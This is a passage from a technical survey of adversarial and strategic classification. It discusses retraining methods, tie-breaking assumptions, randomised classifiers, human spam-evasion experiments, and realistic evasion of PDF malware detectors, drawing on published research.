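The first inequality is more useful because it shows that the classifier the learner has is no worse than its training loss. The proof doesn't establish how close that classifier is to the best one. RAD can also overestimate the danger, because it counts an attacker once for every response it has added. In the example's final data, a threshold of 4.5 has a training loss of 4, although only two attackers can evade it.

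The result depends on three conditions. First, RAD has to stop. It always does if there are finitely many possible instances, because every round except the last adds a new response for at least one attacker. Li and colleagues report that when RAD stopped, it took 5 to 20 rounds. With continuous features, it may go on forever. In the example, the thresholds would then be 4.5, 4.25, 4.125 and so on, approaching 4 without reaching it.

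The second condition is that the simulated responses are the attacker's best responses, since a real attacker might find a better attack than a rough simulation does. For many models, finding the best response is NP-hard. Li and colleagues use a local search, run from several random starting points, that repeatedly picks a feature at random and makes the change to it that helps the attacker most, until progress stalls. If the search has a known chance of missing the best response, they can add an allowance for misses to the bound. With 1,000 malicious instances and a 1% chance of missing the best response to each, their formula gives an allowance of about 19 errors at 95% confidence.

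The third condition is that each attacker has only one best response. Otherwise, a real attacker may choose a different best response that RAD never added.

Keeping the old instances also prevents the cycle in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, where spammers kept returning to tricks that the latest filter no longer caught. Neural network researchers often generate new attacks at every training step and may replace the original instances with them. Li and Vorobeychik point out that the guarantee doesn't cover this practice.

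On Enron data with 30 word features, RAD did nearly as well as the mixed-integer method and was much faster. Li and colleagues also ran RAD with 2,000 word features, using logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. Classifiers trained the ordinary way did badly when the attacker's penalty for edits was small, but the retrained ones did about equally well whatever the penalty.

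### When several responses suit the attacker equally

A learner has to make some assumption about what an attacker does when two responses are equally good. Let S(w) be the set of the attacker's best responses. An optimistic learner assumes the one that harms the learner least and solves

minimise over w the smallest loss in S(w)

while a pessimistic learner assumes the one that harms the learner most and solves

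minimise over w the largest loss in S(w)

Suppose the one-feature example has another benign instance at 3. At a threshold of exactly 3, the attacker at 5 is indifferent between moving by 2 and staying put. An optimistic learner assumes that the attacker stays and expects only one error, the false alarm at 4. A pessimistic learner assumes that the attacker moves and gets through, and finds that no threshold makes fewer than two errors. If the attacker's true limit is 2.01 instead of 2, the attacker does get through, as the pessimistic learner assumed.

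The mixed-integer programme is optimistic because it chooses both the weights and the z variables to minimise the learner's loss. It can also treat an attack that scores exactly zero as blocked, because the constraint on rₐ then allows either value. Requiring blocked attacks to score at least a small positive amount would prevent this.

Brückner and Scheffer's assumptions give every sender a single best response, so optimistic and pessimistic learners agree. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025) object in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* that this turns a pessimistic problem into an easier optimistic one and oversimplifies what attackers can do. The objection matters only if real attackers often face ties that affect the learner. With a label payoff, for example, a sender is indifferent between two emails that pass the filter at equal cost. Under the 0/1 loss, the learner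 makes one error whichever email the sender chooses, but under the hinge loss the emails' scores can make a large difference.

To solve their earlier pessimistic model, in which the attacker generates new spam, Benfield and colleagues replace the two players' problems with equations that the solution must satisfy under certain conditions. A filter with 1,000 words gives 5,000 equations in 3,001 unknowns, and the algorithm searches for the values that come closest to satisfying them all. But these equations can also hold at points that aren't solutions, including points where the attacker has a better response. They are also necessary conditions for a Nash equilibrium, so the algorithm may find a classifier suited to simultaneous moves instead of the best one to commit to.

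Training against too much of this simulated spam made the classifiers worse. On both email and product reviews, they did best when the attacker could generate only 5% or 7.5% as many malicious items as the training data already contained. In every test year except 2003, the email filter did worst at 25%.

*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pessimistic treatment of ties but requires each altered email to stay similar to its original. It represents each email as a list of 128 numbers produced by a language model and measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists. In the paper's example, the original email warns that an account "has been compromised" and asks the reader to click to recover it. A version saying the account "is in danger" evades the classifier with a similarity of 0.992. A string of random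 letters has a similarity of only 0.735, but the classifier rates it as even more legitimate, so an unrestricted attacker would prefer to send it. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 prevents this.

This minimum limits the attacker as a cost budget would, and the new model did better on average than the unrestricted one. However, cosine similarity ignores length, so doubling every number in the list counts as no change. If the score is linear with no constant term, an attacker who can reach a negative score can therefore lower it without limit by scaling up the list.

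The regression paper applies the same restriction to people who misreport the features of a house or a wine to get a higher valuation. The error was lowest with a minimum similarity of 0.95 and only one or two altered records in training. With many more altered records, the error was about the same as for ordinary regression.

### Classifiers with curved boundaries

The mixed-integer method needs a linear classifier. RAD doesn't, but it still has to find the attackers' responses. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* gives a way to approximate these for neural networks with continuous features. For an attacker with a label payoff and a cost budget of B, the method starts from the function

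c(x′, x_A) + μ₁(f(x′) + ε) + μ₂(c(x′, x_A) − B)

Here ε is a small safety margin, and μ₁ and μ₂ are penalties for being blocked and for exceeding the budget. The algorithm repeatedly changes x′ to reduce the total and raises each penalty while x′ violates the corresponding limit. If the final instance still violates either limit, the algorithm returns the ideal instance.

Because of this final check, every evasion the algorithm reports is real, although it may miss others. This makes it easy to compare two methods that both apply the check, even when the true best response is unknown, because the one that finds more evasions is closer to it.

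An older method uses Li and Vorobeychik's relaxed boundary payoff. With a linear classifier and squared distance as the cost, this payoff makes everyone move by the same amount, so some people go further than they need to and others stop short of a boundary they could have crossed. Across nine datasets, the new method usually found many more evasions of ordinary neural networks than the older one. It found that 12.8% of one set of bank customers could change their label, compared with 0.4% for the older method. For borrowers, the figures were 20.9% and 5.0%. The older method found slightly more on one dataset, 17.3% compared with 15.6%.

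The same paper also changes how the learner trains. Adjusting a weight changes the loss both because the classifier scores the same instances differently and because the attacker responds differently. Earlier training methods ignore the second effect by holding the attacker's response fixed at each step, which, according to the paper, tends to lead towards a Nash equilibrium. The new method includes both effects by calculating how the attacker's response shifts when the weights change.

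Everyone in the experiments could respond to the classifier, as in strategic classification. The table shows the percentage of people the neural networks classified correctly after these responses.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Older responses, held fixed | New responses, held fixed | New responses, both effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 80.8 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| Credit card default | 81.6 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
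| Employees | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| Houses | 93.3 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| HR analytics | 78.8 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Mobile | 62.2 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Statlog | 71.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Water quality | 60.1 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 62.3 |

The version that included both effects gave the best result on six datasets and tied for the best on another, but several differences are within the margin of error. On the mobile data, it scored more than 21 points lower than the version that held the new responses fixed.

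The results may be mixed because neither an exact calculation nor treating the responses as fixed is clearly better in principle. For people who move to the boundary, the two effects cancel out, so an exact calculation hits the flat stretch that led Levanon and Rosenfeld to their strategic hinge. Treating the responses as fixed keeps these people in the calculation but leads the learner to mispredict what will happen to them.

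### Choosing at random between classifiers

So far, the learner has committed to a single classifier. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) ask when switching between two at random is better. They first prove that keeping one classifier secret offers little long-term protection. If the learner could train it efficiently, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can train an almost perfect copy on them. Random switching limits how good such a copy can be, because no single classifier matches all the decisions.

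Suppose the two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of instances, and the learner uses the first with probability p. In a targeted attack, the attacker designs one instance to evade one of the classifiers. It always evades that classifier and evades the other with probability 1 − Δ. The attack's chance of success is therefore

1 − Δ + pΔ if it targets the first classifier, and 1 − pΔ if it targets the second

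The attacker chooses the larger of the two. The learner should therefore make them equal by setting p to ½, even if one classifier is much more accurate than the other. The attacker's chance of success is then 1 − Δ/2. This isn't much protection when both classifiers are good. If each makes 5% errors, they can disagree on at most 10% of instances, so randomising lowers the attacker's chance of success from 100% to 95% at best. Two bad classifiers that often disagree would do better by this measure, but Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend them. They take the result as a sign that a model with only targeted attacks leaves too much out.

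In the model of indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad share of instances instead of one chosen instance, randomising seldom helps. The learner should usually use the more accurate classifier. The main exception is when an attack on that classifier would affect many more instances than an attack on the other one.

In these models, evading the targeted classifier doesn't reduce the attacker's payoff. If editing does reduce it, randomising can help much more, because an attacker may not want to make an edit that only sometimes works. In the original one-feature example, if passing adds 2 to an attacker's payoff and each unit of movement subtracts 1, the best fixed threshold makes one error. The learner could instead use a threshold of 4 with probability 0.49 and 2.9 otherwise.

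An attacker who starts at 5 can move to 4 at a cost of 1, but would pass only 49% of the time, so the expected gain of 0.98 is less than the cost. Moving to 2.9 always works but costs 2.1, which is more than passing is worth. The attacker therefore stays at 5, where both thresholds catch it, and the attackers at 6 and 8 also stay where they are. The only errors left are false alarms at 4, which happen 51% of the time, so the learner expects 0.51 errors instead of 1.

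If the learner raises the probability of the lenient threshold to exactly 0.5, the attacker at 5 is indifferent, and the expected number of errors depends on how the tie is broken. An optimistic learner expects 0.5 errors, and a pessimistic one expects 1. Two descriptions of the attacker that were equivalent for a fixed classifier also differ here. An attacker with a value for passing can weigh the chance of passing against the cost of the edit, while one with only a cost budget needs a further rule for edits that might fail.

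The gain disappears if the spammer can easily resend the same email and the learner makes a new random choice each time. With five attempts, the email at 4 would have about a 97% chance of getting through at least once. Randomising also blocks about half of the messages from the honest sender at 4.

### Moving at the same time

The attackers in this example do not move because they know the learner will keep using the strict threshold half of the time. Without that commitment, the learner would be tempted to switch to a threshold of 4, which would make no errors if no attacker moved. The attacker at 5 would expect this and move to 4, where it would look identical to the benign instance there. The learner would then make at least one error with any threshold. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, the learner expects one error, about twice as many as with the randomised commitment.

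If the attacker breaks ties in the learner's favour, a learner who can commit to a random mix of classifiers never does worse than in a simultaneous game, because they could commit to the mix they would have played anyway. In a zero-sum game, a learner who can randomise gains nothing by committing. In practice the difference can also be small, as it was between the logistic versions of Brückner and Scheffer's two games.

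In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017) study a game in which the attacker and defender move simultaneously. The attacker weighs the reward from an attack against the penalty for being detected, and the defender weighs detection against false alarms. The attack with the highest reward corresponds to the ideal instance, and the modification cost of any other attack is the reward the attacker gives up by choosing it. In equilibrium, the defender chooses at random among thresholds on the attacker's reward.

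Suppose a fraudster keeps whatever they steal but pays a $1,000 penalty if caught, which happens when the theft exceeds the card company's threshold. The company picks the threshold uniformly at random between $200 and $1,200. Someone who steals $700 has a 50% chance of being caught, so their expected profit is $700 − $500 = $200. Someone who steals $1,000 has an 80% chance of being caught and also expects $200. Every amount in the range is equally profitable. A fixed threshold of $700 would let the fraudster take $700 without risk.

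This works only if the card company knows the rewards and penalties. Roussillon and Loiseau extend the model to a learner who is unsure of the attacker's objective and faces several possible types of attacker. To keep a type's expected profit from exceeding a given level, the learner must flag each instance with at least a minimum probability, which depends on what that type would gain from the instance. For each instance, the learner uses the highest of these probabilities across all types. The classifier needs only one adjustable number per type, even with 30 yes-or-no features, which allow more than a billion possible instances.

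## Tests of the assumed utilities against people and real constraints

In most experiments so far, the attacker was a program that minimised exactly the cost function its designers had given it. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, used human attackers instead. They could not realistically recruit enough spammers, so they hired 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid jobs.

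After a short English test, each participant did one or two tasks, for a total of 482 tasks. In each task, the participant had 20 attempts to rewrite one of ten spam or phishing emails so that it passed a filter but stayed close to the original. The first five attempts were practice. The filter used naive Bayes on the 500 words whose frequency differed most between spam and legitimate email, and it was about 91% accurate on ordinary data. In half of the treatments, the software reversed each of the filter's decisions with 10% probability.

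A blocked email scored zero, and one that passed scored 100e^(−1.5c), where c was its modification cost. Some tasks measured c by plain distance, and others used Li and Vorobeychik's cost, which adds nothing for synonyms or near misspellings. (As printed, both costs are whole numbers, so the only possible scores would be 100, 22, 5 and so on. The paper's sample screen shows a score of 57, so the software must have scaled the cost down.) Participants saw their score after each attempt, but the experimenters did not tell them how the filter or the scoring worked, or whether there was any noise. Participants earned $1 plus 4 cents for each point of their best score, up to $5.

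This is a label payoff, because an email that only just passed earned as much as an equally close one that the filter rated as clearly legitimate. There was no cost budget, since an email that passed earned at least as much as one that failed, whatever the cost of passing. The experimenters chose this payoff and paid people to pursue it, so the study tests how well people optimise it, not whether spammers have it. Participants lost points for ruining a sales pitch, but they had nothing to sell and so lost no customers.

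### The effect of noise

The table gives the average scores, along with the predictions of a behaviour model described below. Ke and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the lowest for each task became 10 and the highest became 100.

| Filter | Modification cost | Participants | Behaviour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Plain distance | 24.02 | 28.63 |
| No noise | Substitutions free | 30.06 | 31.61 |
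| No noise | Both together | 26.87 | 29.94 |
| 10% noise | Plain distance | 19.98 | 20.51 |
| 10% noise | Substitutions free | 20.58 | 21.08 |
| 10% noise | Both together | 20.29 | 20.75 |

Participants scored 32% higher without noise, or 64% higher if we measure from 10, the bottom of the scale. The top of the scale is the best score anyone achieved, which may be well below the best possible score, so the averages don't show how far people fell short of a perfect attacker.

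The filter blocked 77% of submissions without noise and 82% with it, but the emails in the two conditions must have differed by more than this gap suggests. When a filter would block most emails anyway, randomly reversing its decisions lets through more emails than it stops. If participants had written the same emails in both conditions, noise would have lowered the share blocked from 77% to about 72%. For the share to reach 82%, the filter would have to block about 90% of the emails from the noisy condition if the noise were removed.

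Noise seems to have misled participants about what worked. Right after a reversed decision, the odds that the filter would block the next email were more than 20 times higher, and each earlier reversal multiplied them by about 1.5. The filter would have blocked about nine in ten of these emails, so most reversals let through emails that would otherwise have failed, and participants probably kept building on them.

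The noise lowered scores only because participants did not know about it. The original email, sent unchanged, has a modification cost of zero and passes 10% of the time. A participant who submitted it in all 15 attempts that counted would have had about a 79% chance of getting it through at least once and earning the full $5.

Ke and colleagues advise email providers to add a small amount of noise to their filters, but warn that this lowers accuracy. The loss is very large at the noise level they tested, because the filter would block one in ten of the legitimate emails it would otherwise deliver.

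### What people changed

Participants made an average of almost 48 word changes per submission without noise and 46 with it. About half of the changes were substitutions, but synonyms made up less than 3% of all edits. Over 45% replaced a word with one that differed by a letter or two. Some of these similarities were accidental, since many short words are nearly alike, but more than 22% of the two-letter substitutions produced something that isn't in the dictionary. Misspellings such as "claerance" were therefore more typical in this experiment than synonyms such as "cash" for "money". Real spammers may be more careful, because misspellings might put off customers, whereas some of the participants could misspell words without penalty.

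Making substitutions free raised the average score by 25% without noise. With noise the gain was only 3%, which could be chance. Substitutions also made up a smaller share of participants' edits with noise (47%) than without it (52%), so participants had less to gain from free substitutions.

The ten emails varied a lot in difficulty. Scores were lower for emails in which the filter's vocabulary covered more of the words. This would happen to some extent even if such emails were no harder to disguise, because the printed cost counts only changes to words in that vocabulary. The rate at which the filter blocked people is better evidence that these emails were harder to disguise. In the noisy condition, covering another 10% of an email's words roughly doubled the odds that the filter would block an attempt. This agrees with the earlier simulations, in which small vocabularies made evasion easier.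 However, coverage varied only between the ten emails, which may have differed in other ways, so the thousands of submissions add less certainty than the reported significance levels suggest.

After their score improved, participants also spent longer on the next attempt and did better. After two blocked emails in a row, they spent less time. The game models don't account for discouragement, so they overestimate how hard it is to stop an attacker who gives up early.

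### A model of the participants

Ke and colleagues used these data to build a model that predicts a person's next edit without assuming that people maximise anything. For each word in the filter's vocabulary, a separate support vector machine predicts whether the person will add or remove that word. Its inputs are the person's last two emails, their demographic details, their previous score and whether the filter blocked them. Further models predict whether someone who deletes a word will replace it with another.

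The model's predictions were more than 97% accurate on average, but people changed fewer than 50 of the 500 words at a time, so a model that always predicted no change would probably have been right at least 90% of the time. Ke and colleagues also considered accuracy insufficient, so they ran the model starting from the original emails and scored its output.

The simulated scores in the table reproduce the effect of noise, and those for the noisy filter are all within 0.6 points of participants' scores. Without noise, the model scored higher than participants under plain distance, so it predicted only half of the benefit they got from free substitutions. The model was trained on data from this same experiment, and new people might behave differently.

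Li and colleagues then used the model as the attacker in RAD, their retraining method. The resulting filter was significantly more robust than an ordinary support vector machine when tested on emails that participants had submitted. They also found that people were much worse at evasion than simulated attackers that optimise, and concluded that assuming such attackers probably overstates the risk in many settings.

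The test was easier for the retrained filter than a real deployment would be, because participants had written their emails to get past the original filter and could not respond to the retrained one. The comparison between people and optimisers also assumes that people edit by hand. In 2016, Ke and colleagues knew of no general tool that automated the editing, but a spammer can now have a language model write hundreds of versions of an email.

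### When the learner assumes the wrong attacker

A learner that can't study its attackers has to guess their payoff. Li and Vorobeychik conclude from their 2018 experiments that RAD is considerably robust to several kinds of wrong guess. A filter that Li and colleagues trained against an exponential cost also withstood attackers with a quadratic one.

Confusing these two costs is a fairly mild mistake. Each feature recorded only whether a word was present, so both costs depend only on how many words the attacker changes. For any given number of changes, both attackers would choose the ones that lower the score most, and they would differ only in when they stop. Training a filter against one attacker therefore exposes it to much of what the other would do.

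Li and colleagues also tested a filter trained on the exponential cost against attackers who could swap equivalent words. This mismatch is more serious, because it affects which edits the attacker prefers as well as how many the attacker makes. They describe their method as robust to this wrong cost too. By contrast, in the earlier results on fraud detectors and image classifiers, training against the wrong attacker made some models less robust.

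All of these simulated attackers could change any combination of the features the learner measured, and the only penalty was a lower payoff. Real attackers have to produce an email that someone can read or a program that runs.

### Changes that break the malware

Most game models work with features rather than files, so they may allow combinations of features that no file could have. For example, adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so an attacker can't add one and reduce the file size without changing something else. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem in detectors of malicious PDF files. It calls an attack realizable if the attacker changes the file itself and the file still does its damage.

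Distance can also overstate or understate how much a change hurts the attacker. A malware author can insert many instructions that do nothing, which moves the features a long way without affecting the attack. Removing one JavaScript tag is a tiny change, but it may stop the malicious code from running.

Tong and colleagues used EvadeML as a realistic attacker. This program inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It creates 48 variants at a time and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, to check whether they still behave maliciously. It keeps the most promising variants and changes them again, for up to 20 generations. It uses the detector's scores but no information about how the detector works.

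They compared this attacker with one that has Li and Vorobeychik's relaxed boundary payoff and a squared-distance cost. In most tests, the cost had a weight of only 0.005. The second attacker would therefore change 200 yes-or-no features to lower the score by a little more than one point, so the model did not restrict it to small changes.

The learner retrained each detector on one of the two attackers. EvadeML then attacked the retrained detector using 100 malicious files that were not used for retraining. The table shows the percentage of files for which EvadeML failed. SL2013 and Hidost use the connections between objects in a PDF, while PDFRate uses the PDF's content and details such as its author and size.

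| Detector | Features | Ordinary training | Retrained on boundary payoff | Same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 yes-or-no | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 961 yes-or-no | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate | 135 numerical | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate | 135 yes-or-no | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

For the first two detectors, the assumed payoff helped a lot, but 30% to 38% of the files could still evade detection. For PDFRate with numerical features, it worked slightly better than training on the real attack. The same payoff can therefore be an adequate guide to attackers for one detector but not for another.

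The fifth column tests a simple correction that stops the simulated attacker from altering conserved features but leaves its payoff unchanged. A feature is conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function. One example is the presence of an object that runs JavaScript when someone opens the file. Tong and colleagues identified eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. Without the correction, the simulated attacker may delete the code that does the damage, and the learner then trains on harmless files labelled as malicious.

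Ordinary statistical methods don't find conserved features reliably. When Tong and colleagues used a linear classifier to select eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved. A feature can predict malware well just because attackers are lazy. For instance, they may leave the author's name blank, but they could easily fill it in if a detector began to check for it.

Conserved features alone are not enough to detect malware well. A classifier that used only the eight from SL2013 stopped every EvadeML attack, but on ordinary files it missed 11% of malware and flagged 4% of harmless files. Conserved features work better as limits on the simulated attacker, while the detector can still use other features too.

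### Knowing one attacker too well

The last column of the table might suggest that a learner should copy the real attack whenever it can. Tong and colleagues tested this by exposing the same detectors to other attacks. One of these, MalGAN, uses a neural network to add innocent features to malicious files. Most of the detectors that had learned to stop EvadeML failed against MalGAN every time. Those trained on the boundary payoff with conserved features fixed stopped all of its attacks. (MalGAN changed only the features in this test, but someone could add the corresponding objects to a real PDF.)

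Another attack exploited a flaw in how PDFRate's software reads files. The attacker wrote keywords such as "JavaScript" in a numerical code that PDF readers understand but the detector did not recognise. A detector that relied only on conserved features then missed every malicious file, because those features seemed absent. The numerical version trained on EvadeML stopped only 30% of the attacks. The yes-or-no version, whose training held the conserved features fixed, stopped 98%, even though the attack had hidden those features.

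These results are a good argument for an abstract payoff. EvadeML is one way of searching for an evasion, and a detector can learn to catch the kinds of evasion it tends to produce without becoming hard to evade in general. Training against an attacker who may change almost anything else with little penalty prepares the learner for a wider range of attacks. However, retraining on the boundary payoff reduced the share of malware that several detectors caught at very low false-alarm rates. Fixing the conserved features recovered much of this loss.

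The evidence comes from one type of file and one method of retraining, and Tong and colleagues defined conserved features only for yes-or-no data. They suggest that a link or an attachment might be a conserved feature in spam. That seems plausible for a phishing email that needs the reader to click, but a scammer who only wants a reply needs neither.

### Attackers who can start from anything

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raise a broader objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They examined research on defending classifiers against small changes to their inputs, mostly images. In well over fifty of these papers, the attacker receives a random example and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and could not find a convincing one.

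Attackers do not always need to make small changes to an existing input. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily to avoid automatic detection, because viewers who want to see the fight will put up with it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which is easier than designing a subtle sticker and works on every car. Spammers have created images from scratch to get their advertisements past filters, so there is no original image to measure distance from.

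The two-payoff model avoids part of this criticism because its cost represents what the attacker loses, not what an observer would notice, and its budget can be large. The cropped boxing match differs greatly from the original in pixels but keeps most of its value, so a suitable cost would be low. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some of the older security research from their criticism, including work on spam that gives a realistic reason for counting changes.

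The assumption that the attacker has an ideal instance is harder to defend. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would modify only one particular malicious program when a vast range of programs would do the same job. Some viruses already encrypt their contents and vary the code that decrypts them. A spammer may want to deliver one particular message, or may accept any message that sells the product. In the second case, an email in the training data is just one that the spammer was willing to send, and the learner can't conclude that other emails would be worth less to the spammer.

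Suppose the three attackers in the one-feature example, whose ideal instances are 5, 6 and 8, would each be equally happy to send any of the three. They can still move at most 2 from the instance they start with. At a threshold of 4.5, the attacker at 8 could not evade before, but can now do so by starting from 5, so the learner makes three errors instead of two. The best threshold is still just under 3, with one error. But if the learner sets it at 3 by mistake, all three attackers evade instead of one, and the learner makes four errors instead of two.

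Tong and colleagues tested an attack of this sort, called reverse mimicry. It starts with a harmless PDF and inserts malicious code, so the result looks much more like a legitimate file than the malware in the training data. It defeated most of the detectors that had learned to stop EvadeML. It also got past some detectors that used only conserved features, by putting JavaScript in parts of the file that they didn't examine. A better cost function would not have fixed this, because none of the learner's features reflected the change.

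Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker needs to fool the classifier at all. In the game, having another option limits what the attacker would spend on getting past the classifier. If a spammer could earn the same amount by text message, but sending it cost 3 more than sending an email, they would spend at most 3 on disguising the email. A learner that considered only what a successful email earns would overestimate this limit.

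In his 2023 paper, Vorobeychik largely accepts the criticism of distance measures. He writes that researchers widely understand that the usual distances miss constraints, such as the need to keep malware working, but still use them. Security papers tend to add up changes or use straight-line distance, while image papers often limit the largest change to any one pixel. He attributes this difference mainly to convention rather than analysis of what attackers can do. He mentions several alternatives, including barring changes to essential features, requiring the altered instance to resemble real data, and comparing texts by their meaning instead of their words.

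Costs designed for a particular problem, such as the dollar prices for disguising a card transaction, address the objection more directly, but someone still has to estimate them.

A defender may also be able to raise the real cost of evasion. Gilmer and colleagues note that an imperfect malware detector can still be useful if it relies on features that are costly to alter, or if attackers have little financial reason to evade it. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that current methods of making models robust are expensive and reduce accuracy, and that other design choices may make them unnecessary.
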